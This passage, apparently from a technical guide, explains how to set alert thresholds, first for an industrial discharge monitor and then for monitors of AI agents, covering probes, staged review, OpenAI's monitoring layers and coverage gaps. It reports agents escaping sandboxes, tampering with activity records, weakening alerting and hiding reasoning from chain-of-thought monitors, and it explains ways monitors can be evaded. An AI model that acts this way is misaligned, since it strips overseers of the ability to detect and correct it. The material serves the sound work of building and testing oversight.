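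The engineer first needs to find out whether the instrument or the air has changed. A technician can test the monitor with clean air and then with a check source. If both readings are 4 units higher than a year ago, the instrument has drifted and needs recalibrating, but the threshold should stay the same. If both are unchanged, the duct is carrying more contamination. If a worn filter is the cause, it needs replacing, because raising the threshold would only let the plant keep running with the fault.

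The increase might also have a harmless cause, such as a permitted rise in production. The engineer should confirm this from production records and a separate measurement of the discharge, and should not rely on the plant having run at 24 for months without trouble, because a slow leak would have the same history. Even if the cause is harmless, the usable range is now empty, so the plant needs one of the remedies described earlier, such as averaging the readings or responding faster.

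Small yearly changes to the threshold can hide a slow fault, just as an adaptive baseline can. If the plant raised it by half a unit each year, the threshold would rise from 37.5 to 39.5 in four years and pass the upper bound. Each review should therefore compare the threshold and the readings with the original baseline as well as with last year's.

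## Setting thresholds for monitors of AI requests and agents

The discharge monitor measures a quantity that climbs towards its limit over several minutes. A monitor for an AI system usually scores how suspicious a request or action is, and the harm it is meant to detect, such as a leaked password, either happens or doesn't. The threshold still needs a lower and an upper bound, but the engineer must derive them from different information.

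### Where the score comes from

The score can come from a classifier, a reviewing model or an activation probe. A classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text to estimate the probability that a new text is harmful. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and its probability for "unsafe" can serve as the score.

A reviewing model is a general-purpose language model instructed to rate a conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, had such models write a few sentences of reasoning and then a score from 1 to 10. A model's rating can vary from one run to the next, so for most models they averaged five ratings.

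An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes a probe that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. It uses the activations from just before the model starts to write, so the score is ready before the model acts. Gao captured activations from a model with seven billion parameters without adding measurable delay to a single request.

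An operator can't treat any of these scores as the probability of harm in actual use. Suppose half of a classifier's training examples were harmful, and 90% of the examples it scored at 0.9 were harmful. If one request in 100,000 is harmful in actual use, a request scored at 0.9 has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being harmful.

### A deadline instead of an operational limit

For an agent that works through many steps, the operational limit is a deadline for the alert. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 synthetic transcripts and marked a *harm window* in each harmful one. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so an alert at message 71 would be too late.

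The upper bound is the highest threshold that still produces an alert early enough to stop the final action. Suppose data leaves at message 68, and a monitor gives message 25 a score of 7 and message 67 a score of 9, with no score above 7 in between. A threshold of 7 raises the alert 43 messages before the data leaves, but a threshold of 8 raises it only one message before.

Many windows in the benchmark are short. The median is ten messages for *decomposition attacks*, in which a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, and two for *prompt injections*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. An agent can get through two messages in seconds, so a person can intervene only if the system holds the action for review.

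Raghav's results suggest that warnings may come just as late in other settings. In Raghav's simulated episodes, one AI agent had instructions never to share a secret, and another agent kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds. Raghav measured the probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 for identifying the call (a single request to the model) that leaked the secret. One call earlier, the AUROC was 0.75. For predicting whether an episode would ever end in a leak, it was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

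An alert can also come too early. With a false alarm rate of at most 10%, most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested caught 78–96% of the decomposition attacks but raised their first alert inside the harm window in only 14–50%. Nearly all the other first alerts came before the window opened. An early alert still prevents the harm if the system blocks the agent automatically. But a human reviewer may see only harmless preparation, dismiss the alert and let the agent continue.

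A monitor that scores single requests has no signal that rises toward a limit, so its upper bound depends on the share of harmful requests it must catch. If a company decides to catch at least half of the requests for help with a weapon, the upper bound is the score that half of its harmful test requests exceed. If too many harmless requests also exceed that score, no threshold is usable.

### Ten million sessions a day

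Suppose an AI service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The false alarm rate then matters far more than the detection rate:

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 50 | about 1,000 | 4.8% |

If each alert takes five minutes to review, the first threshold requires more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and the second requires 11. A company with 11 reviewers could check about 1% of the alerts from the first threshold and would find about one harmful session a day, compared with 50 from the second, even though the first has a much higher detection rate.

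Even with the second threshold, about 20 of every 21 alerts are false. For half the alerts to be true at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be 1 in 200,000. If the number of harmful sessions fell from 100 to 10 a day, the same monitor would raise five true alerts a day and still raise 1,000 false ones.

Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. Leaks made up about 2% of the calls that Raghav's probe scored, and at one threshold 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. If one call in 10,000 were a leak and the probe kept the same detection and false alarm rates, only about 0.15% of its alerts would be real leaks. Pramod and colleagues report detection at a fixed false alarm rate because that measure does not depend on how common harmful cases are.

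Because almost all traffic is harmless, the lower bound is easier to find once the service is running. An operator who can handle 1,000 alerts a day can set the threshold near the 1,000th highest score from a typical day. The upper bound is harder to find because missed attacks don't trigger alerts, so the operator needs harmful test cases to estimate how many attacks score below the threshold.

### When harmless cases get the top score

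A budget of 0.01% requires a monitor that gives different scores to the most suspicious sessions. Suppose a reviewing model rates sessions from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 0.5% of the harmless ones. A threshold of 10 produces 50,000 false alerts a day and any higher threshold produces no alerts, so no threshold produces the 1,000 a day that the budget allows. The operator could review a random 1,000 of the sessions that scored 10, but this would find only about 2% of the harmful sessions with that score.

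A monitor's false alarm rate generally cannot go below the share of harmless cases that get its top score. Pramod and colleagues found that this share was very high for some monitors. A reviewing model that read the whole conversation and rated the intent behind it caught 96% of decomposition attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 10%, but for prompt injections its false alarm rate could not go below 63%. For another monitor, the lowest possible rate was 86%.

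The likely reason is that the harmless transcripts in the prompt-injection test also contained the attacker's instructions. The agent had read but refused to follow them, yet a monitor that judged the text of the conversation would still detect an attack. When the same model rated only the agent's current action, it caught 99.7% of the injections within the 10% budget.

Finer scores can also help. The average of five whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 can take 46 values, compared with 10 for a single rating, so fewer cases tie. But averaging doesn't lower the score of a harmless session that gets a 10 every time.

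### Counting alarms by action or by task

An AI agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and each gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 5% per action and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in ten actions is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Over 20 actions, the rate is 64%. To keep the rate for a ten-action task at 5%, the engineer would need a per-action rate of about 0.5%.

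Alarms on the same task are rarely independent, and Gao points out that one rate per action is compatible with a wide range of rates per task. Suppose each task has ten actions and 5% of all actions raise an alarm. The rate per task would be 5% if the same 5% of tasks raised an alarm on every action, and 50% if no task raised more than one alarm. The engineer therefore has to measure the rate on whole tasks.

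Raghav's study shows how much the choice of unit matters. Raghav set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls in ordinary episodes, where nobody asked for the secret. Then Raghav tested it on new episodes in which the other agent did ask, and also tried a much stricter threshold that flagged about one in twenty of the episodes where the agent never gave in:

| | Threshold set per call | Threshold set per episode |
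|---|---|---|
| Leaking calls flagged | 31 of 38 (82%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Leaking episodes flagged by the first leak | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Calls flagged where the agent never leaked | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) |
| Episodes flagged where the agent never leaked | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |

Half of the episodes without a leak had at least 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of episodes with 23 calls would have at least one flag. Only 59% of episodes actually had one, because the flags clustered in some episodes. The clustering was probably stronger than this comparison suggests, since 77 flags scattered at random over 51 episodes would have landed in about 78% of them.

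The per-call threshold is useful if an alert only triggers a quick check of one message. If every alert stops the agent, this threshold would interrupt most episodes in which the agent behaved properly. The stricter threshold avoids this but catches only 26% of the leaking episodes, and even that figure is probably optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the same episodes used to test it. A per-episode threshold chosen on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of the new episodes that had no leak, instead of the intended 5% or so.

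The engineer can avoid mixing units by setting the threshold on the highest score from each harmless task. For example, in some tests of *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents used in machine maintenance, thresholds set from separate windows of sensor data made the monitor needlessly withhold decisions more often than its target allowed. Setting them from each machine's whole history kept the rate below the target in every test.

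Some failures develop gradually, with no single action looking suspicious. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) detects these with the cumulative-sum method described earlier. It learns from successful runs to predict the agent's next step, then adds up small deviations from that prediction. It keeps separate totals for the content of the agent's output, the model's uncertainty and the type of action, and raises an alert based on the largest, so a problem that affects only one of them isn't averaged away. But three totals also give three chances of a false alarm, so the engineer must set the threshold using the largest total from each successful run.

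### Gao's four tests

Gao examined whether monitors that rank cases well also make good alarms. The study used four existing datasets, each with a different event to predict:

- **Models Under Pressure:** whether a user's message concerns a high-stakes situation.
- **LASR:** whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, judged before it starts to answer.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent will follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output.
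- **ST-WebAgentBench:** whether an agent using business software in a web browser will fail its task.

For each dataset, Gao built a text monitor, an activation probe and a combination of the two. Gao trained them on one group of cases, then set thresholds on a separate group of normal cases for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence. The thresholds stayed fixed during the test. To pass, a monitor had to detect at least 80% of events at both budgets. Gao chose the 80% requirement in advance, but it is only a convention because the study did not measure the burden of reviewing alerts or blocking an agent.

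The table shows the combined monitor for the first two datasets and the main activation probe for the other two:

| Dataset | AUROC | Normal cases used to set the threshold | Detected at 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Detected at 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 69 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 372 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
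| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 100 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | 23 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

None of the monitors passed, though the first two came fairly close at the 10% budget. Adding activations to the text monitor did raise detection at the 5% budget, from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR.

A second AgentDojo probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for ranking individual attempts. At the 5% budget, however, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions. These figures use different units, since each case covers up to ten attempts at the same task, but they are still a reason not to choose a monitor by its AUROC.

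A monitor can have a high AUROC and still produce useless alarms. Suppose 2% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 98% score lower than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.98. But if at most 1% of harmless cases may trigger an alarm, the threshold has to be higher than every harmful case's score, so the monitor detects nothing harmful. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would cause more false alarms than any operator could accept.

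Gao also trained a LASR monitor specifically to separate cases at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false alarm budget, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The monitor with the higher AUROC can therefore be the worse alarm. However, Gao ran this exploratory test after seeing the results, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so the tests don't show that this kind of training reliably helps.

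The alarm unit also affected these results. In AgentDojo, a case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt scored above the threshold. When Gao recalculated the 5% threshold for one attempt per case, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 harmful cases, compared with 2 of 38 when each case had ten attempts. The numbers are small, but an operator clearly can't use a result for ten attempts to predict the result for one.

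### Why the thresholds failed

Gao separates three causes of failure: too few samples, overlapping scores and changed conditions. Each needs a different remedy.

ST-WebAgentBench, the test mentioned earlier, had only 23 independent normal cases. This was too few, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao does not count the lack of alarms as a success. The test data also had too few independent normal cases, with only 28 despite 2,237 scored actions.

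Models Under Pressure also had a small sample. With only 69 normal cases, the threshold for the 5% false alarm budget had to be at the highest normal score. The actual false alarm rate was only 0.7%, and the monitor probably missed some cases that a lower threshold would have caught.

More normal cases would not have solved the LASR monitors' problem at the 5% budget. The monitors already had 372, and giving calibration a larger share of the available data did not solve it. Even when Gao dropped the 95% confidence requirement, the activation probe detected only 75% of refusals at that budget. The scores of normal cases and refusals overlap too much, so the operator needs a better monitor. About a fifth of the LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but results on the remaining 762 were similar.

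Raghav's probe has a different kind of overlap, between permitted and forbidden disclosures. In some episodes, Raghav changed the agent's instructions to let it share the secret. When the agent shared the secret immediately after reading it, the probe flagged 97–100% of the messages, whether or not the agent had permission. The probe had learned to detect upcoming disclosures rather than upcoming rule violations. In a workplace where agents often share such information legitimately, no threshold could separate harmful disclosures from permitted ones.

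AgentDojo had enough normal cases to set a threshold, but the test used different user tasks from the calibration. The agent, monitors and thresholds stayed the same. The probe's threshold for a 10% budget was the fifth highest of 100 normal scores, so on average about 5% of new normal cases should have exceeded it. In the test, 14 of 75 (18.7%) did. According to Gao, the chance of at least 14 would be less than 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The text monitor had 15 false alarms, so the problem was not specific to activations.

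A change in the mix of tasks can have this effect because false alarms are often concentrated in one kind of work. At the 5% budget, the text monitor's false alarm rate was 2.7% over all AgentDojo cases but 14% on tasks involving the messaging app Slack. A company whose agents mainly used Slack would have a false alarm rate far above 2.7%. The exact rate is very uncertain because there were only two false alarms in total, but operators should check each major type of task separately.

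Normal traffic also includes refused requests, which a baseline can easily omit. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on transcripts in which the agent refused the harmful request as soon as the harm became apparent. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these transcripts on most models. If an operator set the threshold without including refusals in the baseline, an increase in refused attacks could overwhelm reviewers with alerts about harm that the agent had already prevented.

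### Bounding false alarms or misses

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on false alarms or on misses. The monitor checks a model's output as the model writes it and raises an alert the first time the safety score falls below the threshold.

To limit false alarms, the engineer collects *n* harmless outputs and counts how many, *k*, would raise an alert at a proposed threshold. The threshold is acceptable if:

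(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ false-alarm budget

The extra 1 counts the next output as a false alarm. With 99 harmless outputs and a 5% budget, up to four of them may raise an alert. The engineer chooses the threshold that catches the most harmful outputs while meeting this condition.

The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the engineer might have collected, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that exceeds the budget. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that limits this risk to a chosen probability, such as 5%. Gao's method gives this stricter kind of guarantee, and with 99 harmless outputs it would allow only one alert instead of four. The stricter version seems better for an operator who sets the threshold once and relies on it for months, though it misses more harmful outputs.

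The same method can limit misses instead. The engineer applies the formula to harmful outputs, counts those that raise no alert, and picks the threshold with the fewest false alarms that still meets the limit. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% on average, the engineer needs at least 19 independent harmful examples. Real ones are rare, so a company may have to create them.

The engineer can guarantee a limit on the miss rate or the false alarm rate, but not both. When Schirmer and colleagues kept misses very low in a test on mathematical errors, the false alarm rate was high. Guaranteeing both limits would require a monitor whose scores overlap less between cases that should trigger an alert and cases that should not.

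In the experiments, the simple threshold kept the false alarm rate within the chosen limits. The main test used two models' solutions to mathematics problems. One model solved 90% of the problems and the other solved 26%. The simple threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, much earlier than a more complicated method that combines evidence from successive steps. One version of that method also exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the weaker model.

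Detection depended mainly on the quality of the score. A classifier trained for one dataset of harmful text detected almost all the harmful outputs in it, while Llama Guard detected fewer than 80% on another dataset. Replacing a specialised mathematics checker with the model's own confidence in its words reduced detection from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm rate near 30%. These experiments support the method only at false alarm rates of several percent or more. A service with 10 million sessions a day needs rates hundreds of times lower, and guaranteeing them requires far more data.

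Both versions assume that the calibration data and future data are *exchangeable*, which means that if someone shuffled the calibration outputs with next month's outputs, nobody could tell from the scores which were which. A new product feature, a model update or a different group of users can break this assumption. AgentDojo shows how large the effect can be, and the guarantee provides no way to detect when it no longer holds.

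The assumption is much less safe for misses than for false alarms. Ordinary users have no reason to change their behaviour because of the monitor, but attackers do. If attackers disguise their requests, the limit on misses can fail even though the limit on false alarms still holds. A guaranteed miss rate therefore applies only to attacks like those in the calibration data.

### Learning from false alarms

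Developers can retrain the monitor on the false alarms that reviewers identify. These are more useful than randomly chosen harmless cases, most of which the monitor already scores correctly. Retraining changes the scores, so the engineer must then set the threshold again using a separate, representative sample of normal traffic. Reviewed alerts aren't representative, because they all scored above the old threshold.

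Raising the threshold may not remove many false alarms unless it also removes true ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied 510 alarms from monitors of AI agents, of which 239 were false. The true and false alarms had similar scores. Of the 27 alarms with the least suspicious scores, only 12 were false, about as many as would be expected in a random sample of 27.

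They therefore trained a separate model to rank the alarms by how likely they were to be false. For each combination of dataset and monitor, they trained it on 40 agent runs that people had verified as safe, plus alarms that nobody had labelled. The safe runs had not triggered the monitor, so they differed from the false alarms the model was supposed to find. To compensate, they adjusted the safe runs to resemble ones that the monitor would only just flag. Of the 27 alarms that the model ranked as most likely to be false, an average of 22.7 were false, compared with 17 for the best existing method of this kind.

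A company could use this ranking to clear false alarms quickly or to find examples for retraining, but it shouldn't dismiss alarms without reviewing them. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, the new method again did better than the existing one. Among the 5% of alarms ranked most likely to be false, it found 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for the existing method. But that 5% contained about 200 alarms, so more than half of them were genuine.

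Reviewers' mistakes can also make a retrained monitor worse. If a reviewer dismisses a real attack and the developers add it to the harmless examples, the monitor learns to give similar attacks lower scores. The developers should therefore retrain the monitor only after the second check on closed alerts, described earlier, and then repeat the detection tests.

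## Staged review of AI alerts, and what it misses

A company that handles 10 million AI sessions a day can't afford to have a large model read every one closely, and a monitor cheap enough to run on all of them raises too many false alarms for people to review. Developers therefore often run a cheap, sensitive monitor first and send only the sessions it flags to slower, more expensive reviewers. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes work in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrived at the same design, using activation probes first and a language model for the cases the probes flag. Probes suit the first stage because they reuse numbers the monitored model has already computed.

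Suppose a probe detects 98% of harmful sessions and has a false alarm rate of 10%. A reviewing model then reads the flagged sessions, with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If the two make their errors independently, the rates multiply:

detection rate = 0.98 × 0.90 = 88%

false alarm rate = 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%

With 100 harmful sessions among the 10 million, a day's traffic looks like this:

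| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | about 10,000,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 98 | about 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the reviewing model as well | 88 | about 20,000 |

The reviewing model alone would detect 90 harmful sessions, but it would have to read all 10 million sessions and would raise 200,000 false alerts. If each review costs one cent, adding the probe cuts the daily cost from $100,000 to about $10,000 and reduces the number of detections by about two.

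Even 20,000 false alerts are about twenty times as many as the 11 human reviewers in the earlier example could handle. A third stage with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would cut the false alerts to 1,000. But every stage also removes some true alerts, so only 79 harmful sessions would reach a reviewer.

The first stage has to be sensitive because no later stage checks the sessions it clears. If the developers raised the probe's threshold until it detected only 70% of harmful sessions, the whole system could detect at most 70%, however good the later reviewers were.

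### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published an account of its own staged system on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, numbered from 0, followed by human responders. They look for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, such as deception or unauthorised access. According to NDTV Profit and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the layers work as follows:

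- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible at the cost of false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a reviewing model that reads the agent's recent conversation, its use of tools and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
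- Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence, then decides whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses this layer only for sensitive work. Elsewhere, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of OpenAI's most advanced models, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. No probe can wrongly clear these sessions, but the reviewing model has to read all of them. That seems a sensible use of money where the models are most capable and have the most access to the company's own systems.

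Where the probes do run, OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. According to Diario TI, the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

OpenAI runs an adapted version for some customers' use of its most capable models, which doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This works when an agent acts against its user's wishes, because the user will want to stop it, but it would be useless against a user who wanted the harm. One of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces has no such monitoring, and promises not to retain some customers' data can limit the data available to the monitor.

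OpenAI's account gives no detection rates, so nobody outside the company can repeat the two-stage calculation for this system. OpenAI does report that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. It acknowledges that part of Sol's advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol.

### When every stage misses the same thing

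The figures of 88% and 0.2% depend on the stages making independent errors, but the stages often make the same mistakes. A security engineer's legitimate request may contain attack code that both the probe and the reviewing model flag. If the probe wrongly flags every session that the reviewing model would wrongly flag, the combined false alarm rate is 2% instead of 0.2%, and the example produces 200,000 false alerts a day instead of 20,000.

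If the probe misses 2% of harmful sessions in real use and the reviewing model misses 10%, the two together can't miss more than 12%, however their errors overlap. But both rates come from tests, which contain the kinds of attack that developers already know about. A blind spot that both monitors share can raise both miss rates at once in real use.

Suppose a fifth of real attacks are of an unfamiliar kind, of which the probe detects 50% and the reviewing model 20%. Together they detect 10% of these attacks. They still detect 88% of the familiar ones, so the overall detection rate is:

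0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 10% = 73%

Adding more reviewers in sequence can't fix this, because each can only dismiss cases that the earlier stages flagged. An agent can therefore escape staged review by fooling just one stage, whereas to cause harm outside, it has to get past all of the wider set of protections described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. These include sandboxes (isolated environments for running agents), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

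Chain of thought is one likely source of shared blind spots, because the reviewing model and the investigating agent both read it. If a monitored agent leaves its real plan out of its written reasoning, both miss the same evidence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in September 2026, which found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. In one test, Astra wrote disproportionately less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a newer safety report, which found that Astra's successor was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

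Training can make the problem worse. A model that earns less reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, and OpenAI has observed agents doing this. So when a training example triggers a monitor, OpenAI keeps the example in training and leaves the reward unchanged. This protects the monitor's detection rate, but the model may still be rewarded for misconduct.

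Another weakness is that agents may be able to edit the records used in review. If every stage relies on the same record, an agent can undermine every stage by altering it once. Chetan Arora, a software academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that about one in five of the agents involved in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had tried to tamper with their own activity records.

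Arora also lists slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose, and coordination between agents. Roughly 700 agents worked together in the Hugging Face attack, and he says none looked suspicious individually. Reviewers that each read one agent's transcript would miss the coordination, so at least one stage should count alarms across the whole group. Layer 3's network logs are useful for the same reason, provided the agents can't edit them.

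### What a random sample can prove

OpenAI's 5% sample gives the sampled activity a second route to review, but it adds few detections. In the example, the probe clears about 9 million sessions a day, of which two are harmful. Reviewing 5% of those sessions would add 450,000 reviews and about 9,000 false alerts a day, and would find a missed harmful session only about once every 11 days. The sample is more useful for measuring how much the probe misses.

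Suppose the sample for one day contains no harmful sessions, and that the reviewers would have recognised any that it did contain. If the probe missed *M* harmful sessions, each had a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stayed out is:

0.95 multiplied by itself *M* times

The chance of a clean sample is 5.1% with 58 misses and 4.8% with 59, so a clean sample rules out more than 58 missed sessions at 95% confidence. If the probe flagged 98 harmful sessions that day, its true detection rate could be as low as 98 ÷ (98 + 58) = 63%.

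A longer clean period gives a better guarantee, because the limit of 58 applies to the whole period. Thirty clean days would mean no more than 58 misses in the month, or about two a day, which would support the claimed rate of 98%. But a probe that missed two a day would usually fail this test, because the month's samples would include about three of its 60 misses. Each miss found this way suggests about 20 in all.

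These limits depend on how reliably the reviewing model recognises harmful sessions. If it recognises 90% of those it reads, a clean sample is consistent with up to 65 misses. For the unfamiliar attacks, of which it recognises only 20%, a clean sample is consistent with up to 298. The review is therefore a weaker check on the probe when both have the same blind spot. Someone should examine part of the sample by another method, such as comparing it with network logs.

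The sample also tests only the probes. To measure what the reviewing model wrongly clears, the developers need to separately audit the sessions it cleared. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests, along with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to defeat the monitors.

### Response times in two incidents

Each stage adds to the response time. For advanced training runs and internal Codex use, OpenAI's reviewing model checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up memory. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Once raised, high-priority alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Even with the new interval, a person might learn of an incident 45 minutes after it began, and would still have to diagnose it and intervene.

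In the July incident, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its strengthened monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. The company said it believed this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

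The second case was a live incident in September, when a model reached the internet during a training run from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the model exploited a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training while it strengthened its containment.

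Those 18 minutes cover only the part of the response time before the review began. Whether that was quick enough depends on the operational limit. If the limit was damage to another company's systems, and such damage takes hours, as it did in July, 18 minutes leaves plenty of time. But if the limit was any contact with the internet, the model had passed it before the alert.

A 30-hour warning also helps only if someone is there to receive it. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from alerting people around the clock for all traffic. Only alerts from advanced training can page a responder at any hour. Most other alerts go out only in working hours, and this paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic.

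The July incident began in a test, not a training run. An alert from a similar test at 6 pm on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday, which is about twice the warning time in the replay. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically, which would avoid the wait. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. An unanswered alert would then act as a trip, and each false alarm at night would stop someone's work, so the threshold for a critical alert would need its own false-alarm budget.

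The replay is weak evidence that the system would catch the next incident. OpenAI strengthened the monitors after July, already knowing what they had failed to stop. A monitor adjusted with one incident in mind may detect that incident and little else. Even if the developers had never seen the recording, one detection in one trial would show only that the detection rate is at least 5%, at 95% confidence. The recorded agents also couldn't react to being monitored, and no responder had to decide what to do as events unfolded. According to Diario TI, no independent party has published a validation of the replay.

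A fairer test would use several incidents that the developers had not seen when they wrote the monitors' instructions and set their thresholds. It would also run the same settings on ordinary traffic, since a monitor that alerts on everything would catch every replayed incident.

The September case avoids most of these problems, because the monitors and the responder faced an event that nobody had set up for them. But OpenAI's account would not include an escape they missed, so this one success can't show how often they succeed.

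### Traffic that never reaches a monitor

The monitors could not have detected the July escape because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those cybersecurity tests. The original failure was therefore a gap in coverage, and the replay shows what might have happened if the monitors had been running.

OpenAI has since widened that coverage. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which a model can use tools. It also monitors most work by somewhat less capable models.

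METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found other gaps when they tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks in July and August. Diario TI summarises their findings:

- About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor skipped the points at which agents summarise their earlier work.
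- The monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act.
- Two settings under the control of the program sending the requests could switch off monitoring for new agents.

If 10% of harmful sessions never reach the probe, the example's detection rate falls from 88% to 79%. If an agent can postpone review, the response time has no maximum, so no threshold can guarantee a timely alert. A random sample of sessions the probes clear would reveal neither problem, because it would not include the missing sessions.

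The exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from the published summary. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one, but the testers did not assess the later changes.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators working inside a developer test such claims separately. Their list includes whether monitors cover every internal use of the models, whether they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Separating coverage from capability is useful because the remedies differ. A better reviewing model does nothing for traffic it never receives.

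In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened parts of its alerting during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A monitor that raises no alerts therefore needs to be checked too.

Developers can compare the number of sessions the servers ran with the number the monitor scored. A 10% gap like the one in the Codex traffic would show up at once. They can also send known harmful transcripts through the whole chain every day, starting where real traffic enters and ending with the message to the responder. If a working chain detects 88% of these transcripts and the developers send three a day, it would miss all three only about once in 600 days. The agents under review must not be able to edit either check or recognise the test transcripts.

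## Alert thresholds in tests for dangerous AI capabilities

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a major cyberattack. The signal is the test result, and the operational limit is the level of capability at which the model would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Building those safeguards can take months, so the developer needs a warning before a model reaches the limit.

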